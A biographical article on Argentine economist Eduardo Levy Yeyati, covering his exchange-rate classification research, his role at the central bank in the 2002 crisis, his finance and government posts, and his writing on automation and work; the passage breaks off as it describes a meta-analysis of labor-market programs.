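# Eduardo Levy Yeyati: his career from central banking to research on AI and work

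## Training and exchange-rate research, 1989 to 2001

Eduardo Levy Yeyati (born Buenos Aires, 1965) is an Argentine economist who became known for his research on exchange rates and dollarization and now writes mostly about artificial intelligence and labor. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, lists him as a nonresident senior fellow. He is also a full professor at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, a private university in Buenos Aires, chief economic adviser to the financial firm AdCap, and a principal researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council.

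| Years | Main posts |
|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | Economic adviser, planning department, Buenos Aires underground |
| 1991–1992 | Director of statistics, national social security agency |
| 1995–1998 | Economist, International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
| 1999–2007 | Professor at Di Tella's business school; founding director of its Center for Financial Research |
| 2002 | Chief economist, Central Bank of Argentina |
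| 2006–2007 | Senior financial sector adviser, World Bank |
| 2007–2010 | Research and strategy posts, Barclays Capital |
| 2011–2021 | Founding partner, Elypsis (consultancy) |
| 2016–2018 | Advisory posts in the Argentine government |
| 2017–2023 | Founding dean, School of Government, Di Tella |
| 2024– | Senior fellow, Brookings; chief economic adviser, AdCap |

Most of these dates come from Brookings' *Eduardo Levy Yeyati*, his own recent CV, and an older CV on the Brookings site, which stops around 2012 and gives months as well as years. There is little outside confirmation. RePEc, an index of economists and their papers, lists the same doctorate and year, and Americas Quarterly describes him as a former chief economist of the central bank, though he sits on that magazine's editorial board.

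### From engineering to the IMF

Levy Yeyati took a degree in civil engineering at the University of Buenos Aires in 1989. In the first job listed in his CVs, he led a team at the Buenos Aires underground that drew up the technical conditions and investment plan for the system's concession, the contract under which a private company would run it. In June 1991 he moved to the social security agency as head of statistics, where he coordinated a dataset on formal employment and wages and the publication of a monthly report on pay and jobs. Records of this kind leave out informal work, meaning work outside labor registration and social security.

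He completed a graduate program in economics at the Instituto Torcuato Di Tella in 1991, then earned a master's degree in 1993 and a doctorate in 1996 at the University of Pennsylvania. His thesis was called "Three Essays on Macroeconomic Finance".

The two CVs give different dates for his time at the IMF, the Washington institution that lends to countries in financial trouble and reviews their economic policies. The recent CV lists 1996 to 1999, and the older one lists October 1995 to December 1998. The older CV's dates are more plausible because he wrote them down closer to the events and they end before he started at Di Tella, which the same CV dates to February 1999. At the IMF he took part in the regular policy reviews of Colombia and of Antigua and Barbuda, and went to Bolivia and South Korea to advise on monetary and exchange-rate policy.

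Back in Buenos Aires, he founded Di Tella's Center for Financial Research, which he directed until 2006 or 2007 (again, the CVs differ). The center launched indexes of consumer confidence and expected inflation during his tenure, and he calls both "widely used" in his CV. It also funded the research he became known for.

### Pegs, floats and dollar debts

A country with a peg fixes the price of its currency, usually in dollars, and its central bank buys and sells foreign reserves to defend that price. Under a float, the market sets the price. Some arrangements fall in between. A crawling peg moves the price in small, regular steps, and in a "dirty" float the central bank intervenes to dampen swings. The strictest kind of peg is a currency board, under which the central bank backs its money with foreign currency. Argentina had one from 1991 to early 2002, at one peso to the dollar.

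Leaving a dollar peg becomes dangerous when people owe dollars. A shopkeeper might own a building and stock worth 150,000 pesos, earn 5,000 pesos a month after expenses, and owe a bank 100,000 dollars. At one peso to the dollar, the debt equals 20 months of earnings, and the shopkeeper's net worth is 50,000 pesos. Customers pay in pesos, so if the peso falls to three per dollar and the shopkeeper's earnings and property keep their peso value, the debt becomes 300,000 pesos. That is 60 months of earnings and twice the value of everything the shopkeeper owns. An exporter with the same debt but dollar income would be barely affected. The bank is in trouble too, even if it matched its dollar loans to dollar deposits, because its borrowers can't pay.

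Economists call it financial dollarization when residents hold deposits and debts in a foreign currency. Levy-Yeyati, Sturzenegger and Gluzmann (2013) recount in *Fear of appreciation* that some economists concluded a hard peg was the only sensible choice for a dollarized country, because a flexible currency would make a recession worse if devaluation bankrupted firms. Argentina's experience with its currency board did a lot to discredit that conclusion.

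Some biographies credit Levy Yeyati with coining the term "financial dollarization", but neither of his CVs includes this claim. Both list an article of that title that he and Alain Ize published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2002, and a 2006 book on the subject that he edited with Ize and Adrián Armas. He was an early and persistent writer on the subject, but the 2002 title doesn't establish who first used the term.

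### Sorting countries by what they do

Until the late 1990s, most research on exchange rates relied on a list of regimes that the IMF compiled from governments' declarations. Economists in the field knew that these declarations were often wrong. Levy Yeyati and Federico Sturzenegger, a colleague at the Di Tella business school, set out to replace them with a de facto classification, which sorts countries by their behavior. A version had appeared in a university seminar series by May 2000 as *Classifying exchange rate regimes* (Levy Yeyati and Sturzenegger, 2000). The journal version is subtitled "Deeds vs. Words".

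In that later version Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger (2004) compute three numbers for each country in each calendar year:

- the average size of the monthly percentage change in the exchange rate, up or down;
- the standard deviation of those monthly changes, which separates a steady crawl from an erratic path;
- the average size of the monthly change in the central bank's reserves.

They measure the change in reserves against the size of the country's money supply:

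$$r_t = \frac{R_t - R_{t-1}}{\text{MonetaryBase}_{t-1}/e_{t-1}}$$

Here $R_t$ is net reserves in dollars at the end of month $t$, $e$ is the price of a dollar in local currency, and the monetary base is the money that the central bank has issued. A central bank that has issued pesos worth 10 billion dollars and sells 1 billion dollars of reserves in a month scores 10 percent. I think the most important choice in the design is to use reserves as well as the exchange rate, because a currency can be stable either because the central bank is intervening to hold it or because there is little pressure on it, and only data on reserves can distinguish the two cases.

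| Regime | Change in the rate | Volatility of that change | Volatility of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float | High | High | Low |
| Dirty float | High | High | High |
| Crawling peg | High | Low | High |
| Fixed | Low | Low | High |
| Inconclusive | Low | Low | Low |

The two economists used k-means clustering, a standard algorithm, rather than fixed cutoffs for "high" and "low". The algorithm divided the country-years into five groups, placing each in the group with the nearest center, and the economists then matched the groups to the regimes in the table. The first pass put 1,798 of 2,860 country-years in the inconclusive group. The economists ran the algorithm again on only those, which identified milder versions of the same patterns. They then used a simple rule to label most of the remainder as fixed, for instance if the rate had not moved at all.

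The data covered 183 countries from 1974 to 2000 and yielded 3,335 classified country-years: 2,073 fixed, 662 floating and 600 in between. About a third of these classifications differed from the IMF's list. Chile, for example, announced a complicated system of crawling pegs and bands until 1999, but in practice its currency had been close to a pure float since the early 1980s, because the authorities kept moving the official rate to follow the market. Roberto Zahler, a president of Chile's central bank, privately confirmed this reading to Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger. Mismatches in the other direction became common in the 1990s, when about 40 percent of the countries that held a peg in practice did not report one, compared with 15 percent at the start of the 1980s. Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger suspect that governments kept quiet about their pegs to avoid speculative attacks on the currency.

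The classification leaves out interest rates, which a central bank can also raise to defend its currency. The authors reply that a bank usually raises rates by selling reserves and letting the money supply shrink, so the change in reserves already reflects the defense. They add that interest-rate moves without a change in reserves rarely work for long, and that few countries have usable interest-rate data; an earlier index that included interest rates covered only 23 countries. This defense is reasonable for a worldwide dataset but weaker for countries with capital controls, where, as the authors concede, interest rates may have been a more workable tool. Some results also look odd. New Zealand is classified as fixed from 1992, despite long swings in its currency, because its measured reserves moved so much.

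The classification has been widely cited. EconPapers, an online index, counts 568 citations of Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger (2005), the final published version of the article. Levy Yeyati and Sturzenegger (2016), in *Classifying Exchange Rate Regimes*, extended the data to 2014. In a further update, subtitled "20 Years Later", Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger (2022) extended the data to 2021. They kept the method but fixed the centers of the groups so that they could classify each new year. The old results held up well, with only 19 of the original 3,335 country-years switching from fixed to floating when their underlying data had not changed.

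The update reclassifies euro members as floating. The original paper counted them as fixed because none of them has a currency of its own to move. Floats are now the most common regime in the world, which the authors could not say in 2005. The reclassification adds to the number of floats, but they find the same long shift toward floating when they exclude the euro countries. They also find that the gap between the regimes countries announce and the ones they follow has narrowed somewhat. The IMF has since moved to a de facto classification too.

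The paper overstates how much the dataset grew. It reports growth from 3,335 observations to 8,491 (or 8,477, in the introduction), but 3,335 is the number of country-years the original paper classified, while 8,491 is the number of potential country-years before excluding those with missing data. The matching figure for the original is 4,604, so the dataset grew by a bit over four fifths.

### Does the regime matter for growth?

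Earlier research had mostly found that the choice of exchange-rate regime made little difference to economic performance. Levy Yeyati and Sturzenegger thought misclassified regimes might explain this, so they used their own classification in standard growth regressions. *To Float or to Trail* (Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger, 2001) reported first results for 154 countries in January 2001, while Argentina's currency board was still in place. The published version, *To Float or to Fix* (Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger, 2003), extended the sample to 183 countries. In developing countries, less flexible regimes were associated with slower growth and larger swings in output. Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger found no significant effect on growth in industrial countries.

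The paper reports that the link between rigid regimes and slower growth holds under a range of alternative specifications and after correcting for the possibility that weak economies are more likely to keep pegs. The 2001 draft described rigid regimes as "strongly associated" with slower growth, but the 2003 abstract drops "strongly". Levy Yeyati also studied a possible mechanism with Sebastian Edwards. *Flexible Exchange Rates as Shock Absorbers* (Edwards and Levy Yeyati, 2003) examines whether a change in a country's export prices relative to its import prices has a smaller effect on growth when the currency is free to move.

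*Fear of appreciation*, the 2013 paper with Sturzenegger and Pablo Gluzmann, complicates the case for floating. The original classification treated purchases and sales of reserves alike. By the 2000s, however, most central banks that intervened were buying dollars to hold down the value of their own currencies, rather than selling dollars to support it. Levy-Yeyati and colleagues therefore separated purchases from sales and studied the effects of purchases in developing countries from 1974 to 2007. Their regressions compare each country with itself over time and control for export prices, capital inflows and growth in trading partners. They measure intervention first by the change in reserves relative to the monetary base, and then, more strictly, by the change in reserves relative to broad money (cash plus bank deposits), which rises only when reserves grow faster than the money supply.

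A rise of 10 percentage points in the stricter measure was associated with a currency about 1.2 percent cheaper in real terms and growth about 0.2 points higher the following year. With the simpler measure, the growth effect was 0.11 points. These effects were modest compared with the sample's average growth of 3.9 percent, but they did not fade quickly. Over four years, the cumulative gain in the long-run component of growth was 0.22 or 0.46 points, depending on the measure.

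The paper finds no sign that a cheap currency helps exporters, which is the usual argument for one. Export volumes hardly responded, and imports went up. Saving and investment rose. A doubling of reserves relative to broad money was associated with increases of 1.9 percentage points of GDP in saving and 2.4 in investment. At least part of this came at the expense of labor income. The ratio of labor income to capital income, which averaged about 95 percent, fell by roughly 0.6 points for a 10-point intervention on the simpler measure and by 2.4 points on the stricter one, while unemployment fell slightly. The authors argue that a cheaper currency lowers labor costs, and that firms that have trouble borrowing invest the money they save. Dollar debts could easily undo these gains, and the authors presume that governments choose a cheap currency mainly where such debts are small.

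The authors rightly ask readers to take the growth result "with a grain of salt". Good times bring in foreign capital, which pushes the currency up and prompts the central bank to buy dollars, so growth and intervention can rise together without one causing the other. The lags and controls help, but the authors admit that a credible outside source of variation is almost impossible to find in this kind of data. The paper nonetheless won the Centennial Prize of Argentina's economic academy. His CV dates the prize to 2014, which seems more reliable than the 2015 date given in other biographies.

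## From the central bank to the World Bank, Barclays and consulting

Levy Yeyati joined the Central Bank of Argentina in January 2002, the month the currency board ended, and left in July. In his recent CV on the Brookings site, he writes that he managed more than 300 people working on monetary policy, bank regulation, reserves, currency trading and research.

### The crisis of early 2002

By January 2002 the banks had been losing deposits for a year. The central bank's official review of 2002, *Boletín Monetario y Financiero* (BCRA, 2003), puts the fall during 2001 at about 20 billion pesos, or 23 percent. In December 2001 the government restricted cash withdrawals, a measure Argentines called the *corralito* (little pen), and then stopped paying its debts. The currency board formally ended on January 6. For a few weeks the government held an official rate of 1.40 pesos per dollar for foreign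 trade and let the market set the rate for most other transactions. On February 8 it floated the peso, which sank to 3.87 per dollar in late June.

In early February a presidential decree converted most dollar contracts into pesos. Borrowers owed one peso for each dollar, while banks owed their depositors 1.40. A bank with 100 dollars of loans and 100 dollars of deposits therefore had claims of 100 pesos and debts of 140. The government promised bonds to fill the gap but didn't begin to settle the terms until June. Most savings stayed frozen, and holders of the largest dollar deposits would wait until September 2003 for the first of 24 installments. Many savers sued, and judges often ordered banks to pay them at once, in dollars or at the market exchange rate.

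### The CER

The same decree tied the converted loans and deposits to consumer prices through a new index, the CER (*Coeficiente de Estabilización de Referencia*). The index moves every day, at a rate that comes from the monthly consumer price index. Leaving interest aside, a converted debt grows with it:

$$\text{Debt}_t = \text{Debt}_0 \times \frac{\text{CER}_t}{\text{CER}_0}$$

The shopkeeper who owed 100,000 dollars would have owed 100,000 pesos after the conversion, still 20 months of earnings. Figures in BCRA's *Informe Monetario Diciembre 2002* (2002) imply that the CER had added about 39 percent by December. The debt would then have been about 139,000 pesos, or 28 months of earnings if they hadn't risen. At the year-end rate of 3.36 pesos per dollar, the original dollar debt would have cost 336,000 pesos, or 67 months of earnings.

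A saver with 100,000 dollars in the bank would have had 140,000 pesos in February and about 195,000 in December. The December balance was worth only 58,000 dollars, although it would have bought more in Argentine shops than the original deposit had a year earlier, if the saver could have withdrawn it. This helps explain the lawsuits. In December judges made banks pay about 1,066 million pesos on deposits worth 609 million with the CER included.

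Indexing loans to prices was hard on borrowers, because wages lagged far behind. The government delayed the adjustment on loans for six months and later moved many home and personal loans to an index of wages.

Levy Yeyati writes in his CV that he designed and launched the CER. The president imposed the indexing by decree, and the economy ministry defined the index in a resolution. The ministry could have adopted a design from the central bank, but the claim that he designed it rests on his CV.

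### Loans to banks, dollar sales and LEBAC

He also writes that he co-led two committees, one managing emergency loans to banks and the other the daily buying and selling of dollars. The two tasks conflicted, because the central bank lent pesos to banks to pay depositors who were withdrawing their money, many of whom bought dollars. To slow the peso's fall, the central bank sold dollars from its reserves, which took some of the pesos back. It lent banks a net 2.8 billion pesos in the first quarter and 4.9 billion in the second. Reserves fell from 14.9 billion dollars at the end of 2001 to about 8.8 billion in early August, partly because the government was still repaying international lenders.

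In *Reconstruyendo el mercado*, a University of Buenos Aires study, Schvarzer and Finkelstein (2003) describe the central bank's policy in these months as passive, because the market left it little choice. They find it ironic that dollar sales the country could hardly afford helped prevent hyperinflation by absorbing pesos almost as fast as the bank issued them.

The central bank needed a way to absorb pesos without spending reserves. Central banks often do this by selling government bonds, but Argentina's were in default, so from March 2002 the bank sold its own short-term bills, known as LEBAC. It had also issued its own bills between 1989 and 1991, according to *El rol de las Letras del Banco Central* (Carrera, Maciel and Rodríguez, 2021).

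A LEBAC paid no separate interest. Buyers paid less than face value and received the full amount at the end, so the price for each peso of face value depended on the annual interest rate $T$ and the number of days $P$:

$$\text{Price} = \frac{1}{1 + T \times P/365}$$

The first sale raised 38.7 million pesos for seven days at 35 percent a year, so buyers paid about 99.33 pesos for each 100 they would get back a week later. In the second quarter the rate on 14-day bills reached 107 percent, so they sold for about 96.05. Bidders named their prices, the central bank chose a cutoff, and everyone who bid above it paid the lowest accepted price.

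The central bank also tied the interest rate on its emergency loans to the bills. Banks paid four-fifths of the rate on seven-day peso bills, or 28 percent when the bills paid 35. A bank could have profited by borrowing at 28 percent and buying bills that paid 35, but the central bank barred banks that owed it emergency loans from the bill auctions.

At first investors mostly wanted bills tied to the dollar, which made up nearly two-thirds of the total at the end of June. The market for peso bills grew later:

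| End of month, 2002 | Peso bills outstanding | Average annual cost | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Under 0.5 billion pesos | 69% | About 10 days |
| September | About 1.8 billion | 46% | 14 days |
| December | About 3.05 billion | 34% | 103 days |

Schvarzer and Finkelstein say rates fell partly because the central bank started rejecting expensive bids in July. By the end of that month, it was turning down 35 percent of the money offered. Levy Yeyati's claim to have designed and launched LEBAC is consistent with the dates of his job, but most of the success came after he had left. The central bank kept issuing the bills until 2018.

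The currency market also turned in July. Since March the central bank had limited how many dollars banks could hold, and from June it required exporters to sell it their dollars. It sold a net 2.6 billion dollars to the private sector in the first half of the year and bought back 2.2 billion in the second.

### The monetary program and the 3 percent figure

A monetary program is a budget for money creation. The central bank estimates how many pesos its lending will put into circulation and how many the public will want to hold, then plans to absorb the difference. Levy Yeyati writes that he prepared the first such program after the currency board ended and led its implementation. He also writes that it helped contain the currency crisis and bring inflation down to 3 percent by the end of 2002.

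The first version dates from February, and its targets soon became unreachable. Court orders and new exemptions from the freeze released more deposits than the central bank had planned for, and by the end of April it had lent banks more than it had projected for the whole year. It replaced the program with one for July to December. The bank now projected 7.07 billion pesos of new money and a fall of about 0.68 billion in demand. It planned to absorb the resulting excess of nearly 7.8 billion, about 65 percent through dollar sales and the rest through LEBAC.

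The failed first program dates from Levy Yeyati's months in office. His successors carried out the second, which turned out to be too pessimistic. It allowed for almost 6.8 billion pesos of loans to banks between June and December, but net lending in the third and fourth quarters came to only about 450 million. Reserves ended the year at 10.5 billion dollars, against a projected 9.8 billion.

Whether the claim about inflation holds depends on the period. The table combines the central bank's figures with simple conversions to yearly rates. The April-to-September figure is what remains of the annual total after removing the other two quarters.

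| Period | Rise in consumer prices | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2002 | 9.7% | 45% |
| April–September 2002 | About 27% | About 62% |
| October–December 2002 | About 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Whole of 2002 | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| February 2003 | 0.6% | About 7% |

Three percent is a fair, slightly generous description of how fast prices were rising at the very end of 2002. It can't be the inflation rate for the whole year, which was 40.9 percent. The slow price growth was also partly seasonal. The BCRA reported that February's rate of 0.6 percent was less than half of January's.

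The figure also can't show what the program achieved, because other factors helped hold prices down. The economy shrank by 10.9 percent in 2002, which left shops little room to raise prices, and the government refused to let utilities charge more. The peso's recovery, aided by the rules on exporters and capital flows, helped too. In its own report, the central bank predictably gives its policies much of the credit for the stabilization.

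### Who else decided

Levy Yeyati worked under Mario Blejer, who was governor from January to June, according to the Bank of England (2002). Jorge Remes Lenicov ran the economy ministry until late April, and Roberto Lavagna succeeded him. Central Banking's *Aldo Pignanelli named new Argentine cb president* reports that Blejer's resignation letter complained of government meddling in the central bank. Pignanelli, the vice-president, replaced Blejer, and Levy Yeyati left the following month.

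The quarrel continued after Levy Yeyati left. Central Banking's *Lavagna keen on replacing central bank chief* describes public disputes between Lavagna and Pignanelli over monetary policy and how to lift the deposit freeze. The government freed checking and savings accounts on December 2, and Alfonso Prat-Gay became the bank's president nine days later. Levy Yeyati was at the central bank for the worst part of the 2002 stabilization, which spanned two economy ministers and three heads of the bank.

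### His account of the collapse

He was writing about the crisis while still in office. *Argentina's Financial Crisis* (de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2002), a draft dated June 3, 2002, argues that the collapse can be understood only by looking at the currency board and the banks together. The later, more developed version, *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2003), argues that people had overstated the advantages of hard pegs. The currency board brought stable prices and more bank lending, but it also encouraged financial dollarization and did not make governments more disciplined with their budgets. By the end of the 1990s Argentina was in what the three economists call a "currency-growth-debt trap", in which an overvalued peso, weak growth and heavy debts made one another worse.

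De la Torre and colleagues' most interesting argument is that people are more likely to believe in a peg if abandoning it would be ruinous, so the government made leaving more damaging. This was a gamble, and it deepened the crisis when the peg failed anyway. They add that some other ways out would have been less destructive than the one the government chose. Levy Yeyati helped to manage the aftermath of that choice, so he had a stake in how people judged it.

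In 2007 he published *La Resurrección*, a history of Argentina after the crisis, with the historian Diego Valenzuela. Remes Lenicov later gave his own account in a book about his 115 days as minister. El Cronista's *En nuestro país se critica al que hace el ajuste* credits Remes Lenicov with devising the exit from the currency board, and El Litoral's *Remes Lenicov* credits his measures with starting the recovery.

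The output data partly support Remes Lenicov. The economy stopped shrinking in the second quarter of 2002, before the peso had stabilized or the market for LEBAC had grown, and the central bank attributes the first two quarters of growth to net exports. A cheaper peso favors both exports and local substitutes for imports, though imports had also collapsed because people were poorer. This does not refute the argument in *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs*, because an economy can recover even after a destructive exit. Settling that question would require knowing how a different exit would have gone.

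### Two development banks

From April 2005 to April 2006 he was a senior research associate at the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. The older CV on the Brookings site also lists *Living with Debt*, a 2006 book he wrote with Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza on limiting the risks of government borrowing.

In October 2006 he moved to the World Bank, where he was senior financial sector adviser for the same region for about a year. He writes that he led regional studies on catastrophe insurance and on development finance, which covers lending by public and international banks to projects that private lenders neglect. Catastrophe insurance lets a government pay a yearly premium and collect after an earthquake or hurricane, instead of having to borrow when its finances are weakest. He returned to catastrophe insurance in a 2015 article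 with Tito Cordella, with whom he had already written about insuring countries against financial crises. At the World Bank he also worked with the teams that assess the health of countries' financial systems, and led the production of a twice-yearly report on the region's economies.

### Barclays and the work of a strategist

In November 2007 he became head of Latin American research at Barclays Capital, the investment banking arm of the British bank Barclays. LatinFinance, a trade magazine, covered the appointment in January 2008. He was based in New York and reported to Piero Ghezzi, the head of emerging markets research. Rodrigo Valdés, a former chief economist of Chile's central bank, joined as chief Latin American economist under Levy Yeyati. The magazine describes his earlier job at the Inter-American Development Bank as financial sector adviser, but both CVs list it as a research post.

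Barclays bought much of the failed American bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, and Levy Yeyati writes that he managed the integration of Lehman's Latin American research team. That November he became head of emerging markets strategy, with a team of 30 strategists in New York, London and Singapore. By his account, the team ranked best in its class in a 2009 survey by the magazine *Institutional Investor*. From September 2009 to September 2010 he was global strategist, writing weekly pieces on what was moving asset prices and quarterly reports on world trends. He also designed an emerging markets benchmark, a standard portfolio that investors can measure their results against.

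A market strategist advises investors on what to buy and sell. Much of the economics is the same as at a central bank, whose economists study where the currency is heading and what the bank should do about it. But a strategist can't set policy, and instead judges whether the market price is wrong.

In mid-2002, a strategist and a central bank economist would have used the same peso forecast differently. The peso was trading near 3.8 per dollar at the end of June. One-year forward contracts, which fix a price today for an exchange later, carried an implied yield of about 150 percent, which put the dollar at roughly 9.5 pesos a year ahead. A strategist who expected the dollar to reach only 5 pesos would have told clients to sell dollars forward at 9.5. If the forecast proved right, the clients would have made 4.5 pesos on every dollar, even though the peso had fallen. A central bank economist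 would have looked for ways to prevent the fall.

Levy Yeyati also kept giving policy advice in public. In a blog post covered in Central Banking's *Realign lats*, he argued that Latvia should carry out a contained devaluation of its currency, the lats, rather than float it or adopt the euro. Although he was known for research favorable to floating, he did not recommend it everywhere.

### Elypsis and AdCap

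He returned to consulting in Argentina in March 2011 as a founding partner of Elypsis, where his CV lists him as a partner until 2021. He led a team of 15, including economic, financial and political analysts and election pollsters. Political analysis matters to investors in Argentina because a new minister or central bank president can change the rules on currency trading overnight. When Juan Carlos Fábrega resigned as head of the central bank in 2014, El Cronista's *Recambio en el Central* quoted a report from Levy Yeyati's consultancy that attributed the departure mainly to politics, including Fábrega's resistance to taking orders from the economy ministry. Blejer had left after a similar conflict 12 years earlier.

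The Elypsis years overlap with his government posts from 2016 to 2018, and the CV does not distinguish between running the firm and owning a share of it. Since 2024 he has been back in finance as chief economic adviser to AdCap, where he advises management and supervises the research and strategy team.

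## The School of Government and the turn to the study of work

Soon after Mauricio Macri became president of Argentina in December 2015, he met a dozen intellectuals at the presidential palace. Levy Yeyati was on the guest list in Notife's *Mauricio Macri se reunió con un grupo de intelectuales*, which gave his fields as macroeconomics, international finance and banking. He then held several policy posts in which employment was a recurring subject, and in May 2018 he published a book about the future of Argentine jobs.

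### Policy posts, 2014 to 2018

In 2011 he joined the board of CIPPEC, a non-party public policy think tank in Buenos Aires, which he chaired from 2014 to 2016. He told El Cronista in April 2026 that about 15 years earlier he had written a CIPPEC proposal for a New Zealand-style pension, which would pay every older person the same amount regardless of contributions.

Such a pension would matter most to people in informal work. A restaurant cook paid off the books builds up no pension contributions and can't easily claim severance pay. The cook would get little or no pension under a contributory system, but the same amount as a bank clerk under a flat one. Levy Yeyati said the idea circulated in Congress, but he conceded that most people prefer the contributory system.

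His letters as chairman were mostly about growth and leadership. In one that CIPPEC published around its fifteenth year, he asked union leaders to defend "more and better" jobs before a larger share of a shrinking economy, and business leaders to demand productivity before tax cuts.

In 2016 he became a director of BICE, a state bank that finances investment and trade. In his CV on the Brookings site, he writes that he designed its flagship program, Primer Préstamo (first loan), for small firms that had been shut out of credit. *Plan Productivo Nacional* (2017), a set of slides from the production ministry, advertises a first loan for small firms as a way to create jobs. This fits his description of the program but doesn't confirm that he designed it.

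From March 2016 to March 2017 he was also president of the National Production Council, a body at the production ministry. His CV lists the position as honorary and mentions no proposals. The ministry's plan from that period promised "more and better jobs", but the engineer Ruben Fabrizio (2016) complained in *Proyecto Productivo Nacional* that the government had published only the plan's broad outlines. One concrete part was an agreement for Vaca Muerta, a large shale field, though there is no sign that the council shaped it. The government would guarantee the price of gas until 2020, companies would invest 5 billion dollars in 2017, and unions would accept measures to raise productivity.

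His planning work dealt with labor more directly. As an adviser to the chief of cabinet in 2016 and 2017, he led ten experts who drafted a four-year plan for President Macri. He writes that the plan laid the basis for Macri's fiscal, labor, social security and tax proposals. He then ran Argentina 2030, the government's long-term strategy program, and chaired its council of senior advisers.

The program held public meetings around the country. The Argentina 2030 team wrote up one in Mendoza, where participants in a session on employment disagreed about whether technology would reduce the total demand for labor, but agreed that it would change the skills employers wanted and so threaten the pay and stability of people already in work. They wanted the state to shift some of its protection from firms to workers, mainly through retraining. Most favored a mixed system in which the state would teach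 general skills and companies would teach specific ones on the job. According to the team's summary, this system had yet to be built.

Levy Yeyati also directed *100 políticas para la Argentina del 2030* (Abeledo, Aguinis and colleagues, 2017), a collection of short essays in which contributors ranging from physicists to a film director proposed policies. Roxana Maurizio wrote about unemployment protection and active policies against informal work, and José María Fanelli proposed a cabinet of ministries to coordinate employment policy.

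Little of the labor agenda became law. El Cronista reported that the production minister, Francisco Cabrera, told a radio station there was "no labor reform planned", and that two of Macri's deputy chiefs of cabinet later presented tax and labor reforms to his party. Congress passed tax and pension changes in December 2017, but the labor bill stalled. In 2019 Levy Yeyati told IDEA, a yearly business conference, that Argentina was "overdiagnosed and underexecuted". El Cronista quoted him as saying he had told the same audience this two years before.

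### *Después del Trabajo*

By May 2018 he had left Argentina 2030 and was presenting *Después del Trabajo* (After Work) at CARI, a foreign affairs council in Buenos Aires. Wakeman (2018) quotes him as saying there that the eight-hour workday "is heading towards extinction". He argued that people fear this because they equate losing work with losing income, and that losing one need not mean losing the other.

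The economic historian Carlos Colabello (2019) summarizes the book's argument in a review for the journal *Cuyonomics*. Machines can now do tasks that until recently only people could do, and the effects will reach every part of society. Levy Yeyati doesn't claim to know whether there will be more jobs or fewer, and thinks the kind of work that remains matters more. Argentina is exposed because its workers have low or middling skills and many students drop out of secondary school and university.

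Better schools would help slowly. The book distinguishes the stock of workers, who are already trained, from the flow of new ones. If people work for 40 years, about one in 40 workers is replaced each year, so even a perfect school reform would reach only a quarter of the workforce in the ten years after its first graduates started work. At CARI he said that the workforce of the next 25 years consisted of people who already had jobs and households, not high school students.

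He therefore recommends short courses that combine classroom and workplace learning, which people would repeat several times in their careers. Yet he considers it "quite improbable" that a 40-year-old can retrain for a new occupation. These positions are hard to reconcile, because he doubts that the adults who most need such courses would benefit from them.

The book also argues that social protection depends too heavily on having an employment contract, and compares three ways of changing this:

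- The United States deregulated without adding protection, which weakened unions and widened wage gaps.
- Germany kept strong agreements for workers in its competitive industries and allowed looser, worse-protected "mini-jobs" elsewhere.
- The Scandinavian countries leave more wage bargaining to individual firms, while unions, employers and the state jointly run a training fund that is open to all employees.

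Levy Yeyati thinks the Scandinavian model would suit Argentina best. But a fund for employees would miss many Argentines. The book describes how companies and public agencies hire regular staff as *monotributistas*, self-employed people who pay a simplified tax and get modest social security in return. Others have no formal benefits.

Colabello's main objection, which concerns these workers, is that much of the analysis still assumes a world of employers and employees. He asks whether social security should instead cover everyone, including people who don't work. The objection is only partly fair, because the book has chapters on independent work and universal income. He also notes that the closing pages rely on market discipline, business and the state to balance growth and distribution, and leave workers out of the search for a solution.

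At IDEA, Levy Yeyati said that more than half of Argentine workers were informal or independent, and that this made them less subject to disruption. He also doubted that cheaper labor alone would bring poor people into formal jobs. He asked the executives there how many would hire a *piquetero*, a member of the street protest movements of the unemployed, if the wage were lower. Only a few raised their hands. The show of hands was dramatic but weak evidence, since executives at a conference aren't a representative sample of employers. *Problemas estructurales del mercado laboral en Argentina* (Colombo, Hernández et al., 2024) gives the high cost of formal employment as one reason for the shortage of formal jobs. Levy Yeyati and the paper could both be right, because a lower cost would help only workers whom firms already consider employable.

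In December 2018 CIPPEC, which he no longer chaired, published *¿Robots en las pampas?* (Albrieu and Rapetti, 2018) on the same subject. It too recommended adapting workers' skills to new technology and revising social security and employment contracts.

### The School of Government and CEPE

Levy Yeyati became founding dean of Di Tella's School of Government in 2017, while still running Argentina 2030. By his account, he managed more than 100 professors, researchers and administrators. He created graduate programs in education and urban policy, and executive degrees in climate change, data science, gender policy and public health. He is still described as dean in some undated biographies, but according to his CV he held the post until 2023. It is listed among his former jobs in the author's note that Planeta de Libros published with his 2024 book *Automatizados*.

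He founded the Center for Evidence-Based Policy (CEPE) at the school, and it worked mostly on projects for governments. In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires paid it to design a secondary school track that prepares students for jobs. The province of Buenos Aires funded a pilot reform of early childhood centers. CEPE and a Harvard team also prepared a development program for the city, which seems to be his most substantial work on urban policy. His CV lists the funders and dates of these projects but no results.

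With Martín Montané, a colleague at Di Tella, he also wrote *Mapa del trabajo argentino 2019*, which looks beyond unemployment and wage bargaining to the share of the whole population that works. The reason is simple arithmetic:

$$\frac{\text{Output}}{\text{Population}} = \frac{\text{Output}}{\text{Workers}} \times \frac{\text{Workers}}{\text{Population}}$$

A country can raise its output per person by making each worker more productive or by employing a larger share of its people. If the employed share rises from 40 to 44 percent and output per worker stays the same, output per person rises by 10 percent.

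### What works in employment policy

CEPE's largest employment project studied which active labor market policies work. These are programs that help people into jobs, such as training, placement services and wage subsidies. Levy Yeyati, Montane and Sartorio (2019) released a first version of *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?* in July 2019. The published article (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025) covers 668 estimates of the effects of 102 programs, drawn from 73 studies.

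All of the studies are randomized trials, in which chance decides who is offered a place. To compare programs across countries and currencies, the economists express each effect as a percentage of the control group's result:

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{\text{Average of those offered a place} - \text{Average of the control group}}{\text{Average of the control group}}$$

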